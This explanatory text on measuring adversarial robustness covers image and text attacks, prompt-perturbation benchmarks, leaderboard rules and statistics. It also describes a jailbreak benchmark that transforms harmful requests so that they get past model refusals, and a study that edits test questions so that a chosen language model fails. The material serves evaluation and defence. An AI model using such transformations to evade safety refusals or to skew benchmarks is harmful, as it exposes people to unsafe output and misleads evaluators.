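The worst task score is the better summary for an encoder that people will use in ways its developers can't foresee, because it shows how poorly the encoder could perform on a task they choose. It is also noisier than the mean, since it depends on one dataset and a single badly trained head can determine it. The mean suits someone who expects to use the encoder for a mix of tasks similar to the benchmark's. Anyone with one task in mind needs that task's score, so the full table should be public whichever summary is used for ranking.

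Neither summary covers a system that runs several heads on the same image. A driving system may use one encoder for both segmentation and depth, and an attacker needs to break only one of them. Testers can score such a system by counting an image as correct only if every head stays within an agreed error under every attack. This requires images labeled for all the tasks. As with combined perturbation sets, the resulting score can be well below the lowest score on any single task.

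## Perturbing text and prompts

Most of the perturbations described so far change an image's pixel values, and testers can make those changes very small. But the smallest possible edit to text adds, removes or replaces a whole character, which a reader can usually see.

Changing a single letter can also reverse the meaning of a sentence, as when "the drug is now safe" becomes "the drug is not safe". Swapping two letters to get "the durg is now safe" looks worse but doesn't change the meaning.

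In many sentences, changing a single letter or word can change the correct answer. Even the smallest edit budget therefore allows such edits, so text has no natural ε.

Text also requires a different search method from images. PGD moves every pixel a little along the gradient, but a small step away from one word's embedding usually doesn't land on another word, so testers have to choose among complete edits. If a sentence has 20 words and each has ten candidate replacements, there are about 1.16 million ways to change up to three of them. This is far fewer than the number of perturbed images within a pixel budget, but testing each one requires running the language model again.

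### Substitutes for a norm

The simplest substitute for a norm is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. Testers can count it in characters or words, and it resembles the ℓ0 measure for images. However, it doesn't reliably reflect changes in meaning. Adding one word to "The film was good" reverses its meaning to "The film was not good", while "I did not enjoy the film" means nearly the same as that second sentence but is six word edits away from it.

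Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, measured this for paraphrases that they had checked by hand for equal meaning. They divided the edit distance between two versions by their average length:

$$d(x, x') = \frac{2 \times \text{EditDistance}(x, x')}{|x| + |x'|}$$

The word-level average was 0.72. A budget large enough to allow these paraphrases would also let an attacker replace most of a request.

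Another substitute is the distance between sentence embeddings, on the assumption that texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. Frank and Afli (2026), in *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)*, compared this distance with people's ratings of how faithfully a language model had rewritten each text. For most kinds of rewriting the rank correlation was about −0.2, so the embeddings of more faithful rewrites tended only weakly to stay closer to the original. For texts that the model had expanded and then summarised, it was +0.03. The ratings averaged about 4 out of 5, which leaves less variation to correlate, and the test used only one encoder. Still, a limit on embedding distance would have been a poor filter for these rewrites. Such a limit would also be circular in a benchmark of text encoders, for the same reason as with CLIP's distance between images.

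People are the best judges of whether an edit changes the answer, but they are too slow to check the thousands of candidates that a search may generate. Testers therefore use automatic measures during the search and ask people to judge the edits that remain. These judgements still need to be treated with care, because Frank and Afli found signs that some of their crowd workers had used language models to do the rating, despite confirming that they hadn't.

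### AdvGLUE and PromptRobust

AdvGLUE, a benchmark from 2021, combined all of these measures. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues built it by applying 14 methods for producing adversarial text to five tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. The tasks include judging the sentiment of film reviews, spotting duplicate questions and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

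Adversarial GLUE searched for edits that fooled one of three models, all based on the language models BERT and RoBERTa. Automatic filters then discarded any edit that failed to fool the other two. They also removed examples in which more than 15% of the words had changed and, for edits to whole sentences, kept the versions closest to the original under BERTScore, a similarity measure based on embeddings. Five people labelled each remaining example, which stayed in the benchmark only if at least four of them chose the original label.

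Most edits were rejected, with average rates ranging from 86% for sentiment to 96% for duplicate questions. Automatic filters removed 60% to 80% before anyone read them. Of the rest, 30% to 40% failed because annotators disagreed and 20% to 30% because the majority chose a new label. Taking the middle of each range, the filters remove 70 of every 100 successful edits, disagreement removes about 10 and a changed label about 8, which leaves roughly 12. This breakdown doesn't support the abstract's explanation, which attributes a rejection rate of around 90% to edits that changed the meaning or misled the annotators.

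People rejected more than half of the edits they saw. That share is a better estimate of how many machine-made edits are invalid than the 90% figure, because an edit that fools only one model may still preserve the meaning perfectly. Agreement among annotators ranged from 0.11 to 0.38 across tasks before the filtering and from 0.44 to 0.67 afterwards, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

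Adding typos worked more often than substituting words. On the largest inference task, about 9% of attempts to add typos both fooled a model and passed every filter, compared with 1.5% to 3.5% for the other kinds of word edit. Readers can recover a misspelled word, but a near-synonym may change the meaning without looking wrong.

The finished test set has 4,978 examples, including some written by people, which did not go through these checks. DeBERTa, the best model in the original comparison, scored 92.7 on GLUE and 60.9 on AdvGLUE. ELECTRA fell from 93.2 to 41.7. These scores are mainly of historical interest because both models are now old. They also don't measure worst-case accuracy, because every model receives the same stored examples. Those examples were chosen because they fooled models related to BERT and RoBERTa, so a later model can do well on them and still fail on edits that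 nobody has searched for.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust*, moved the perturbation from the test item to the instruction. People often give a language model one prompt, such as "Classify this review as positive or negative", and apply it to many items. If $P$ is the prompt and $x$ an item with correct answer $y$, the search is

$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{C}} \sum_{(x,y)} L\big(f([P+\delta,\, x]),\, y\big)$$

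where $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of allowed edits. The maximum is outside the sum, so the search looks for one bad prompt for the whole dataset, not the worst prompt for each item.

The benchmark has 4,788 adversarial prompts for 13 datasets. The prompts fall into four levels, and the table shows what share of their clean score models lost on average at each level. The ranges cover two methods.

| Level | Kind of edit | Average loss |
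|---|---|---|
| Character | Typing errors | 17–21% |
| Word | Synonyms and words that fit the context | 31–33% |
| Sentence | Irrelevant text at the end | 11–12% |
| Meaning | Wording typical of speakers of other languages | 22% |

The paper's introduction gives a higher figure of 39% for word edits. Adding three worked examples to the prompt reduced the average loss from about a third to about a fifth.

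At least 85% of the people in a small study found the edited prompts acceptable. This is a weaker check than AdvGLUE's, because a reader can accept an instruction as one a user might write even if its meaning has changed slightly. Word edits caused the largest losses, and the two methods used to make them were also among those with the highest rejection rates in AdvGLUE. Some of the 31% to 33% loss may therefore come from prompts whose meaning had changed.

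The losses ranged from 8% for GPT-4 to 69% for Vicuna, an early open model. Because of the cost, Zhu and colleagues did not search for prompts that would lower GPT-4's performance. They tested it with the prompts they had found for ChatGPT, which lost 18%, so a direct search would probably have found a larger loss for GPT-4.

### The average prompt and the worst prompt

Cao and colleagues tested how much a model's performance depends on which of several good phrasings a user chooses, without adding typos or distractions. They took requests from AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow everyday instructions, and had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each. People then corrected the paraphrases so that each was fluent and kept the original meaning.

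A version of GPT-4 compared each model's answer with a reference answer that GPT-4 had written and estimated, as a percentage, the probability that the model's answer was better. A score of 50 therefore means equal quality. For each request, Cao and colleagues took the mean, lowest and highest scores across 11 versions, including the original, then averaged each of these over all requests.

| Model | Original wording | Average | Worst | Best |
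|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 16.3 | 15.3 | 4.4 | 36.6 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 29.6 | 31.0 | 8.7 | 62.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 25.6 | 19.5 | 5.4 | 43.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 27.5 | 24.0 | 4.8 | 52.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 32.2 | 29.2 | 9.4 | 54.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.6 | 21.8 | 4.2 | 45.3 |
| ChatGPT | 17.5 | 20.0 | 5.4 | 39.9 |

Llama 2 70B slightly outperformed the reference with the best phrasing of each request, but scored 9.4 with the worst. The worst score depends on how many phrasings the tester tries. It was 29.2 with one phrasing, 17.5 with three, 13.9 with five and 9.9 with ten. It was still falling at the eleventh, so the true worst case is lower.

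Cao and colleagues found no reliable way to identify the worst prompts in advance. The Llama models had the same worst prompt on only 2% of requests, and the overlap across all seven models was close to zero. A model's answers were not reliably better when it found the prompt's wording more predictable. When shown its best and worst prompts and asked which would produce the better answer, Llama 2 70B chose correctly 59% of the time.

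One remedy was to give the model all the paraphrases and average its predictions for each next word, which took several times as much computation. Llama 2 70B then scored 31.4 whichever phrasing the user chose, higher than its previous average. But Llama 2 13B scored 17.3, well below its previous average of 24.0. Letting the models rewrite the prompts themselves worsened results for all three Llama models.

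The gap between the worst and best scores is weak evidence that some phrasings are systematically worse than others, because chance alone could produce a gap of roughly the same size. Suppose the scores for each request were random draws from a normal distribution with Llama 2 70B's average of 29.2 and standard deviation of 15.6. The lowest of 11 draws would average about 4 and the highest about 54, close to the observed 9.4 and 54.9. Sending the original prompt 11 times and taking the worst score would control for this. If a model's answers vary at random, that score will also fall, and only the difference between it and the worst score across phrasings is due to the wording.

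### Whether rewording acts like noise

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, argue that small changes to a prompt mostly act like noise, and that models become robust to these changes as they master a task. They gave nine open models 100 questions from each of six datasets, ranging from film reviews to graduate-level science. They tested each question in 24 versions, which differed in phrasing, worked examples, random added characters or the temperature setting, which controls how much a model's answers vary.

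A model counts as robust on a question only if all 24 answers agree. Average accuracy on a dataset explained 92.4% of the variation in this measure of robustness. Every model scored between 95% and 97% on the film reviews, but the share of reviews for which a model gave the same answer to all versions ranged from 81% to 94%. No type of change was consistently harder than the others.

Some of this relationship is unavoidable, since a model that is nearly always right will nearly always give consistent answers. To account for this, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues calculated how often the answers would agree if errors occurred at random. A model with accuracy $p$ on each version would get all 24 right with probability $p^{24}$, which is 48% for an accuracy of 97% and less than 1% for 80%. The models' answers agreed far more often than this because their errors tended to occur on the same questions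 across versions, like the 40 errors on four images in the first example.

This is mostly compatible with the finding by Cao and colleagues that larger models had higher average scores but no smaller spread, although the two results appear to conflict. The models Cao and colleagues tested averaged between 15 and 31 on open-ended requests, which is far from mastery, and Ashury-Tahan and colleagues would also expect unstable results at that level. Cao and colleagues also measured robustness by standard deviation, which tends to be small when scores are close to zero and so can rise as a weak model improves. The worst and average scores both roughly doubled from the smaller Gemma model to the larger one. Both studies found that bad prompts follow no general pattern.

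The measures also differ in that Cao's worst score reflects the quality of an answer, while agreement does not measure whether the answer is correct. A model that gives the same wrong label 24 times therefore counts as robust. Models with similar accuracy can also differ in agreement. The larger of two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b, was robust on 78% of questions in one dataset and the smaller on 56%, although their accuracies were a point apart.

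Ashury-Tahan and colleagues suggest that researchers may need to measure robustness less, because it will improve as performance does. This is reasonable for ordinary variation on tasks that models have mastered, but it doesn't follow for worst-case accuracy. Even among the film reviews, between 6% and 19% received a different label under at least one harmless variation. And even if these changes are noise, someone who can try many versions can still find one that fails.

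Searching may also explain why PromptRobust found clear differences between kinds of edit and the later study didn't. PromptRobust looked for the prompts that did the most damage to a given model, while Ashury-Tahan and colleagues used variations fixed in advance. The models are also several years apart, so the comparison is loose. The later study did not include strong adversarial attacks or closed models.

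### Text encoders and model size

Frank and Afli's Harder Text Embedding Benchmark tests whether text encoders still work well when a language model has rewritten their inputs. It covers tasks such as sorting news stories by topic and judging how similar two sentences are. The rewriting happens during the test and differs between runs, so developers can't train on a fixed set of altered texts. There are eight transformations in three groups:

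- Wording: paraphrasing, translating a text into another language and back, and switching between formal and informal style.
- Length: expanding a text, summarising it, and expanding it before summarising it.
- Language: translating all the texts into one randomly chosen language, or each text into a different one.

Three people rated each of 100 rewrites per transformation, 4,800 ratings in all, and every transformation passed the required average of 3 out of 5. To check the labels more directly, Frank and Afli asked people to rate the similarity of sentence pairs from 0 to 5, before and after rewriting. The rating changed by no more than one point for 88% of paraphrased pairs, 90% of translated pairs and 96% of pairs that the model had expanded and summarised. Average ratings hardly changed, so most labels seem to hold, but the check covered only one dataset and three transformations.

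Across 11 encoders and 19 English datasets, the transformations lowered the average score by 8.4 points. Without the language group, which includes tests of encoders trained only for English, the loss was 4.6 points. Frank and Afli advise leaving that group out when evaluating a system that will only receive English.

They also compared encoders of different sizes within three model families. Larger encoders scored higher on both the original and the rewritten texts, but the gap between the two stayed around five points in most cases. Larger encoders did lose less from translation.

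Whether this counts as improved robustness depends on the measure. If an encoder's original score rises from 60 to 75 and the gap stays at five points, the loss as a share of the original score falls from 8.3% to 6.7%. The result fits Cao's finding that spread need not shrink as models improve, but it does not rule out greater stability closer to a perfect score.

All of these figures are averages over transformations, so gains on some transformations offset losses on others. Some encoders improve on longer texts, and one gained 4.7 points on multilingual data when the language model expanded the inputs. A worst-case measure would take the lowest score for each text across the eight transformations, at least for tasks that score texts separately.

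### Matched prompts in a jailbreak benchmark

Safety testing checks whether a model that refuses a harmful request will still refuse it after someone rewrites the prompt. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get past such refusals. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from MLCommons, a consortium that develops standard tests for AI systems.

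The benchmark uses matched prompts. Each of 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 categories, goes to a system unchanged and then again after transformation. The aim of the request, the generation settings and the method of judging the response stay the same, so differences between requests can't account for the change in score. With NVR for the share of responses that do not violate the safety standard, the main result is

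$$\text{Resilience Gap} = \text{NVR}_{\text{baseline}} - \text{NVR}_{\text{attack}}$$

The choice of requests helps avoid floor and ceiling effects. In a trial with 12 systems, a request qualified only if at least two systems answered it unsafely. Maple and colleagues then favoured requests that most of the systems handled safely, because if a system already answers the plain request, perturbing the request cannot make the system stop refusing.

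Each test consists of one prompt and one response. The attacker has black-box access, controls only the prompt, and can't adapt it to earlier responses. The benchmark leaves out images and systems that use tools. The first version tested eight models, all with public weights.

The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.1% for plain prompts to 18.7% for transformed ones. The average increase was about 21 percentage points for the three smaller models, but three of the five larger ones gave fewer unsafe responses to the transformed prompts. Maple and colleagues could not tell whether these three models had recognised the attempt, had failed to understand the rewritten requests, or had given answers that the automatic judge misread.

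The gap also depends heavily on the share of unsafe responses before transformation, so readers need the shares before and after as well as the difference. Requests about violent crime had the largest gap, 15.1 points, because models answered only 1.6% of them unsafely at first, compared with 16.7% after transformation. For sexual content, the share fell from 20.3% to 17.7%, giving a negative gap, but the final share was still slightly higher than for violent crime.

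Errors by the judge make the result harder to interpret. On human-labelled responses to attacks, the judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. A judge with those error rates would flag at least 37.9% of any set of responses, but the benchmark reported only 18.7% as unsafe under attack. The labelled responses must therefore differ from the benchmark's, so applying these error rates to its scores would not correct them. If the judge wrongly flags safe responses more often on transformed prompts than on plain ones, its errors account for some of the gap between the two scores.

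The benchmark reports the average result over transformations, not the worst. For each attack, Maple and colleagues chose the version that had worked best on three models in a preliminary trial, so the average covers strong transformations, but they did not look for the most damaging one for each system and request. A worst-case score would count a request as safe only if every transformed version got a safe response. Suppose a tester applied all 11 transformations in the published results to every request and got the same average of 18.7% unsafe responses. The share of requests with at least one unsafe response would be 18.7% if the failures always fell on the same requests, and about 90% if they fell independently.

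## Scores, submission rules and upkeep

After running several attacks on every test input, a tester has a table of results with a row for each input and a column for each attack. The order in which the tester combines the rows and columns changes the score. Let $c_{ia}$ be 1 if the model is right on input $i$ under attack $a$ and 0 if it is wrong, with $n$ inputs and $m$ attacks. Then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \min_{a} c_{ia} \;\le\; \min_{a} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} c_{ia} \;\le\; \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i}\sum_{a} c_{ia}$$

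The left-hand side takes the worst result for each input and averages over inputs, which matches the definition of robust accuracy. The middle term is the accuracy under the most effective attack, and the right-hand side is the average accuracy over all attacks.

Croce and Hein's results for two CIFAR-10 defences show how much this matters. These are the accuracies, in percent, that each method of combining AutoAttack's four attacks gives:

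| Defence | Average over attacks | Most effective attack | Worst result per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral training | 47.0 | 31.2 | 29.4 |
| Mądry's training | 46.7 | 44.3 | 44.0 |

Bilateral training has a slightly higher average accuracy across the four attacks, although its robust accuracy is nearly 15 points lower. Two of the attacks work badly against it and raise its average, and adding more ineffective attacks would raise it further. Accuracy under the most effective attack alone gives the right order here, but it still overstates bilateral training's robust accuracy by almost two points because the other attacks broke 184 images that this attack missed.

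### What went wrong with DEEPSEC

DEEPSEC, the 2019 benchmark that averages over attacks, ran 16 attacks against 13 models, according to *AttackBench* (2024). Carlini (2019) objected in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis* that this averaging ranked the wrong defence first. A defence called NAT had the highest average on CIFAR-10, but earlier attacks had shown it to be less accurate than Mądry's training under every measure of perturbation size.

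DEEPSEC also averaged over attacks that use different measures of perturbation size. Carlini calculated that a score of 60% would then mean that attacks fail 60% of the time when the attacker picks a measure at random (ℓ∞ with 50% probability, ℓ2 with 45% and ℓ0 with 5%) and then picks one of the attacks for that measure at random, which no real attacker would do.

The columns of the results table also have to cover the same inputs. DEEPSEC perturbed images to fool an undefended model, then tested a defended model only on the images that succeeded. An attack called LLC fooled the undefended model with 134 of 1,000 images, and 39% of those, about 52, also fooled a defended model. ILLC, a stronger version with several steps, fooled the undefended model with all 1,000, and 16.3% of those, or 163, also fooled the defended model. LLC's percentage is more than twice as high, even though ILLC fooled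 the defended model with about three times as many images.

Reimplementing other people's attacks and defences also introduced errors. DEEPSEC's version of the fast one-step attack fooled one MNIST model on 30.4% of images, while Carlini's version fooled the same model on 66%. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) avoided part of this risk by testing defences with their developers' code and trained models.

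### Between the average and the worst

Robust accuracy treats an image that fails under one perturbation in ten the same as an image that fails under one in a billion. Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, proposed a family of measures that runs from the average to the worst case. If $L(\delta)$ is the model's loss on an input after perturbation $\delta$, and $\mu$ is a probability distribution over the allowed perturbations, the measure is

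$$\|L\|_{\mu,q} = \Big(\mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim \mu}\big[L(\delta)^q\big]\Big)^{1/q}$$

The tester chooses $q$. At $q = 1$ this is the ordinary average, and as $q$ grows, the largest losses get more weight. The tester then averages the result over inputs.

Suppose the loss is simply 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and a share $p$ of perturbations causes an error. Raising 0 or 1 to a power changes nothing, so the measure equals $p^{1/q}$:

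| Share of perturbations that fail | $q=1$ | $q=2$ | $q=10$ | $q=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.93 |

Both rows approach 1, the worst-case result for an image with any failure at all. The exception would be failures with zero probability, which this measure would miss at every $q$. Rice and colleagues avoid this problem by using a smooth loss, which is also high near its maximum.

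The result is hard to estimate when $q$ is large, because a few rare perturbations determine it and random draws seldom include them. Rice and colleagues start with random draws and then increasingly favour perturbations with a high loss, using the gradient to find them. Their estimate is the geometric mean of the losses along the way. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with $q = 1{,}000$, random sampling gave 1.2 and this method gave 5.0, which they treat as more accurate.

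They compared three ways of training a CIFAR-10 network, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03. The last column is the loss under a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts, and lower is better throughout:

| Training | $q=1$ | $q=10$ | $q=100$ | $q=1{,}000$ | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.45 | 0.84 | 2.72 | 4.99 | 18.14 |
| With random noise | 0.41 | 0.55 | 1.49 | 3.14 | 14.24 |
| Adversarial | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 1.41 |

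Training with noise is best at $q = 1$ and $q = 10$, and adversarial training is best from $q = 100$ on. Someone choosing between these networks would have to decide which $q$ fits their situation, and there is no obvious way to tell whether a delivery robot, for example, needs $q = 10$ or $q = 100$.

The tolerance $\rho$ that Robey and colleagues use is easier to interpret. An image counts as correct if the model's chance of error on a perturbation drawn from a stated distribution is at most $\rho$. With $\rho = 0.01$, an image counts as correct if the model errs on one perturbation in 1,000, but not if it errs on one in ten. Checking this also takes little computation. If 299 random draws produce no error, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%.

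Both measures depend on the distribution of perturbations, which is often a guess. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a conservative estimate for when that distribution is unknown. Attackers search for harmful perturbations instead of sampling at random, so a benchmark of adversarial robustness still needs the per-input worst case as its main score.

### How RobustBench runs its leaderboard

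A public leaderboard needs rules about which models it accepts, because a fixed set of attacks works badly on some of them. Croce and colleagues exclude three kinds of model from RobustBench:

- Models whose output has a zero gradient with respect to the input, for example because they round the pixel values. The attacks that get round this need tailoring to each model.
- Models that use randomness when they classify. The same image can receive different answers on different runs, so even the definition of robust accuracy changes.
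- Models that solve an optimisation problem for every input. Computing gradients through that process is very difficult or extremely expensive.

They argue that uncertified defences of these kinds often make attacks harder without making the model much more robust. They also acknowledge that the rules could discourage useful research. The rules keep randomized smoothing off the main list despite its certificates, along with purifiers based on random diffusion.

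A new entry needs a public paper, and its developers must give the maintainers the trained weights, which can stay private. The maintainers then run AutoAttack themselves instead of relying on the developers' figures. They allow temporary entries without weights but mark them as unverified and may remove them later. Every ImageNet evaluation uses the same 5,000 images, whose identifiers are public. The maintainers also fixed the version of an image-processing library because different releases changed a model's clean accuracy by up to 0.16 points. Storage cost $2 a month in 2021.

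AutoAttack prints a warning if its black-box Square Attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points below what the gradient attacks achieved. Such a gap is a common sign of gradient masking. Croce and colleagues added the warning after testing k-WTA, a defence that keeps only the largest outputs of each layer. Running Square Attack from 30 starting points instead of one reduced k-WTA's accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%.

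The RobustBench leaderboard shows each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy anyone has demonstrated for it, and ranks models by the second figure. The April 2026 copy of its main CIFAR-10 list has 99 entries, including an undefended network at 0%. A network by Bartoldson and colleagues ranks first at 73.71%. The maintainers list the reliability of the AutoAttack result as unknown for about a third of the entries, mostly old ones. No entry comes from a paper later than 2024, which may mean that fewer people submit models or that the maintainers have less time.

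One of the two flagged entries adds a differential-equation layer to an existing robust network. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 71.28%. Perturbations generated against the existing network lowered the modified network's accuracy to 64.20%, below the existing network's own 66.56%.

### The MeanSparse case

A similar thing happened at the top of the list without any warning from AutoAttack. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, took networks that were already robust and added a simple step before each activation function, with no further training. For every channel, meaning one of the feature maps that a layer computes, they measured the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of its values over the training images. The new step replaces any value close to the mean with the mean itself:

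$$a_{\text{out}} = \begin{cases} \mu & \text{if } |a_{\text{in}} - \mu| \le \alpha\sigma \\ a_{\text{in}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The reasoning is that small variations around the mean carry little information about the picture, but an attacker can exploit them. A small $\alpha$ hardly affected clean accuracy. Adding the step to Bartoldson's network raised its accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%, a new record.

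The output is constant within the flat zone, so the gradient there is zero. Amini and colleagues acknowledged that this masks gradients, and they ran two checks on a smaller network. Accuracy under the Square Attack, which needs no gradients, rose from 57.37% to 60.30%. They also designed an adaptive attack that avoided changes the new step would block. It lowered accuracy only from 53.89% to 53.56%, compared with 51.56% for the same network without the step.

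Both checks suggested a real gain of two or three points. But when evaluators combined AutoAttack's two APGD attacks with BPDA, the standard remedy for blocked gradients, the gain disappeared. The table shows the standings for CIFAR-10 and those that RobustBench lists for CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 categories:

| Test and network | Original network | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, best known attack |
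|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66 | 44.78 | 42.25 |

All three modified networks ended up scoring below the originals. AutoAttack's warning didn't appear because it is triggered only when Square beats the gradient attacks, and Square was much weaker than those attacks on MeanSparse. The claim was probably also harder to doubt because an improvement of 1.57 points over the previous record looks like ordinary progress, unlike a 30-point gain in accuracy with no adversarial training.

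It is less clear whether MeanSparse made Bartoldson's network worse or just failed to improve it, because 73.71% and 73.10% differ by only 61 images out of 10,000.

### Sampling error

Test images are a sample of the images that a model might meet, so a different sample would give a slightly different score. If a model has robust accuracy $A$ on $n$ randomly chosen images, the 95% confidence interval is approximately

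$$A \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{n}}$$

The 95% confidence interval for a score of 74% is about ±0.9 points on 10,000 images. On 1,000 images it is about ±2.7 points, which is wide enough to cover the gap between first and fourth place on the CIFAR-10 list. Halving the interval takes four times as many images.

Repeating an attack on the same images shows how much the score varies with the attack's randomness, but not how much it depends on the choice of images. Amini and colleagues considered significance tests unnecessary because repeated runs of AutoAttack give nearly identical results. Croce and colleagues did get a standard deviation of only 0.016 points across four random seeds on one CIFAR-10 model, but all four runs used the same images. The standard error from the choice of images was about 0.48 points, 30 times as large. Other attacks vary more between runs. When Carlini ran DEEPSEC's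 one-step attack 16 times, its success rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. DEEPSEC had reported no error bars.

Comparing two models by their separate intervals wastes information if both took the same test. An unlucky sample with many blurry or ambiguous pictures lowers both scores, and this shared bad luck cancels out in the difference. Images that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't help to separate them. Only the images on which exactly one model is right do. If there are $D$ of these, and the two scores are close, the 95% interval for the difference is about

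$$\pm 1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{D}}{n}$$

The scores of MeanSparse and the network it modified differ by 0.61 points. Treating the scores as independent gives an interval of ±1.2 points, so the difference could easily be chance. With a paired comparison, the interval is ±0.39 points if the two networks' results disagree on 400 images and ±0.88 if they disagree on 2,000. The difference is statistically significant if they disagree on fewer than about 970 images, which seems likely for two versions of the same network, but the accuracies alone don't show the number of disagreements. Leaderboards should therefore publish the result for every image, which takes almost no effort.

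These intervals don't account for error from using a weak attack. MeanSparse's original score of 75.28% has an interval of about 74.4% to 76.1%, but the better attack gave 73.10%, which is below that range.

### Edits that lower one model's score

Whoever chooses the test items can also influence a ranking. In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) tried to edit multiple-choice questions so that one chosen language model would fail and others would be unaffected. They took 285 questions from MMLU, a widely used test covering 57 academic and professional subjects. They edited the question or the instruction but not the answer options.

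They made the edits with two existing methods, BAE, which replaces words, and DeepWordBug, which changes characters. Used normally, both tended to hurt all the models to some extent. Dubrovsky and colleagues then added a filter that accepted an edit only if the target model got the question wrong and the other models got it right. These are some of the results, in percent correct:

| Questions | Mistral-7B | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
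|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59 | 74 | 69 |
| Words edited against Mistral | 46 | 74 | 71 |
| Characters edited against Mistral | 47 | 75 | 69 |
| Characters edited against Llama | 59 | 75 | 63 |

The order of these three models stays the same, but in another comparison the order changed. Qwen2-7B originally scored 74% and the smaller Qwen2-1.5B scored 58%. After word edits aimed at Qwen2-7B, it scored 58% and Qwen2-1.5B scored 62%.

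The researchers also trained a language model to write whole paraphrases that would mislead Qwen2.5-7B. After three rounds, Qwen2.5-7B's score had fallen from 81% to 71%, and the other models had lost much less. Raising a chosen model's score was harder. The researchers raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by five points, but Llama's fell by 16.

The evidence is limited in several ways. The models are small and no longer recent. Some of the largest score drops in the study come from one subject, college chemistry, so the table above omits them. Without the filter, word edits lowered Qwen2-7B's score to 52% in one comparison and 69% in another, though both seem to describe the same attack. The study used automatic checks, not human reviewers, to test whether the edits kept the meaning. The other models' correct answers give some reassurance that the edited questions still made sense. However, the filter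 guarantees those correct answers, so the results provide little evidence of how a model outside the filter would do.

If a benchmark tests every model on the same stored set of perturbed items, its designers can tilt the ranking by searching for edits that make a rival's model fail. They can also tilt it by accident, as AdvGLUE's designers may have done when they selected items that fooled BERT and RoBERTa models. The fairest protection is to run the same search separately against every model. If that costs too much, the designers should at least disclose which models they used to select the items. Dubrovsky and colleagues also recommend independent audits and regular changes to the pool of questions.

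### A worked specification

A benchmark for image encoders could put all this together as follows. The particular numbers are one reasonable choice among many.

| Item | Choice |
|---|---|
| Claim tested | A linear head on the frozen encoder keeps working under any change of up to 4/255 per colour value, even if the attacker knows the weights of both |
| Perturbation set | ℓ∞ budgets of 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255, applied to a stored 224 × 224 image before the encoder resizes it |
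| Label check | Three people label 300 successful perturbations for each of the five leading encoders |
| Tasks | ImageNet classification, ADE20k segmentation and NYU-Depth V2 depth estimation |
| Attacks | Embedding attack and task attack, run separately on every encoder |
| Images | 5,000 for classification, 1,000 for segmentation and 500 for depth |
| Gradient computations | At most 18.3 million per encoder |
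| Score | Worst result per image, then the mean for each task, then the lowest task |
| Re-attack | Every January |

The attacker has to save the perturbed image as an ordinary file, so the tester rounds it to whole colour steps before checking the model's answer. Since the budgets are whole steps too, rounding never takes an image outside them. Every head gets the same training data and settings.

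To take the worst result per image, the tester needs a score from 0 to 1 for each image in every task. For classification, the score is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. For segmentation it can be the share of pixels labeled correctly, and for depth the share of pixels whose predicted distance is within 25% of the true distance. With 5,000 images, the interval for classification is at most ±1.4 points. It could reach ±3.1 for segmentation and ±4.4 for depth, though fractional scores usually vary less than scores that are only 0 or 1.

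The full evaluation takes up to 18.3 million gradient computations, or about 51 hours on a graphics processor that computes 100 gradients a second. For classification, each image at each budget needs up to 100 gradient computations for APGD with cross-entropy, 900 for the targeted version with nine targets, and 100 for the embedding attack. These 1,100 computations come to 16.5 million over 5,000 images and three budgets. Segmentation and depth use 100 steps of the embedding attack and three runs of 100 steps on the task loss. These 400 steps add 1.8 million computations over 1,500 images and three budgets.

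Few encoders will need that many. If an undefended encoder fails on every ImageNet image under the first attack at 1/255, classification takes only 0.5 million, because those images also count as failures at the larger budgets. The tester also runs the Square Attack at 4/255 on 1,000 of the images, which takes up to 5 million more runs of the encoder but no gradients. The tester flags the result if Square breaks more than two images that survived the other attacks.

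If a step inside an encoder blocks gradients, the tester must also run the attacks with BPDA, which would have exposed MeanSparse. Encoders that use randomness are tested with attacks that average over it, and are listed separately because their scores aren't quite comparable with those of other encoders.

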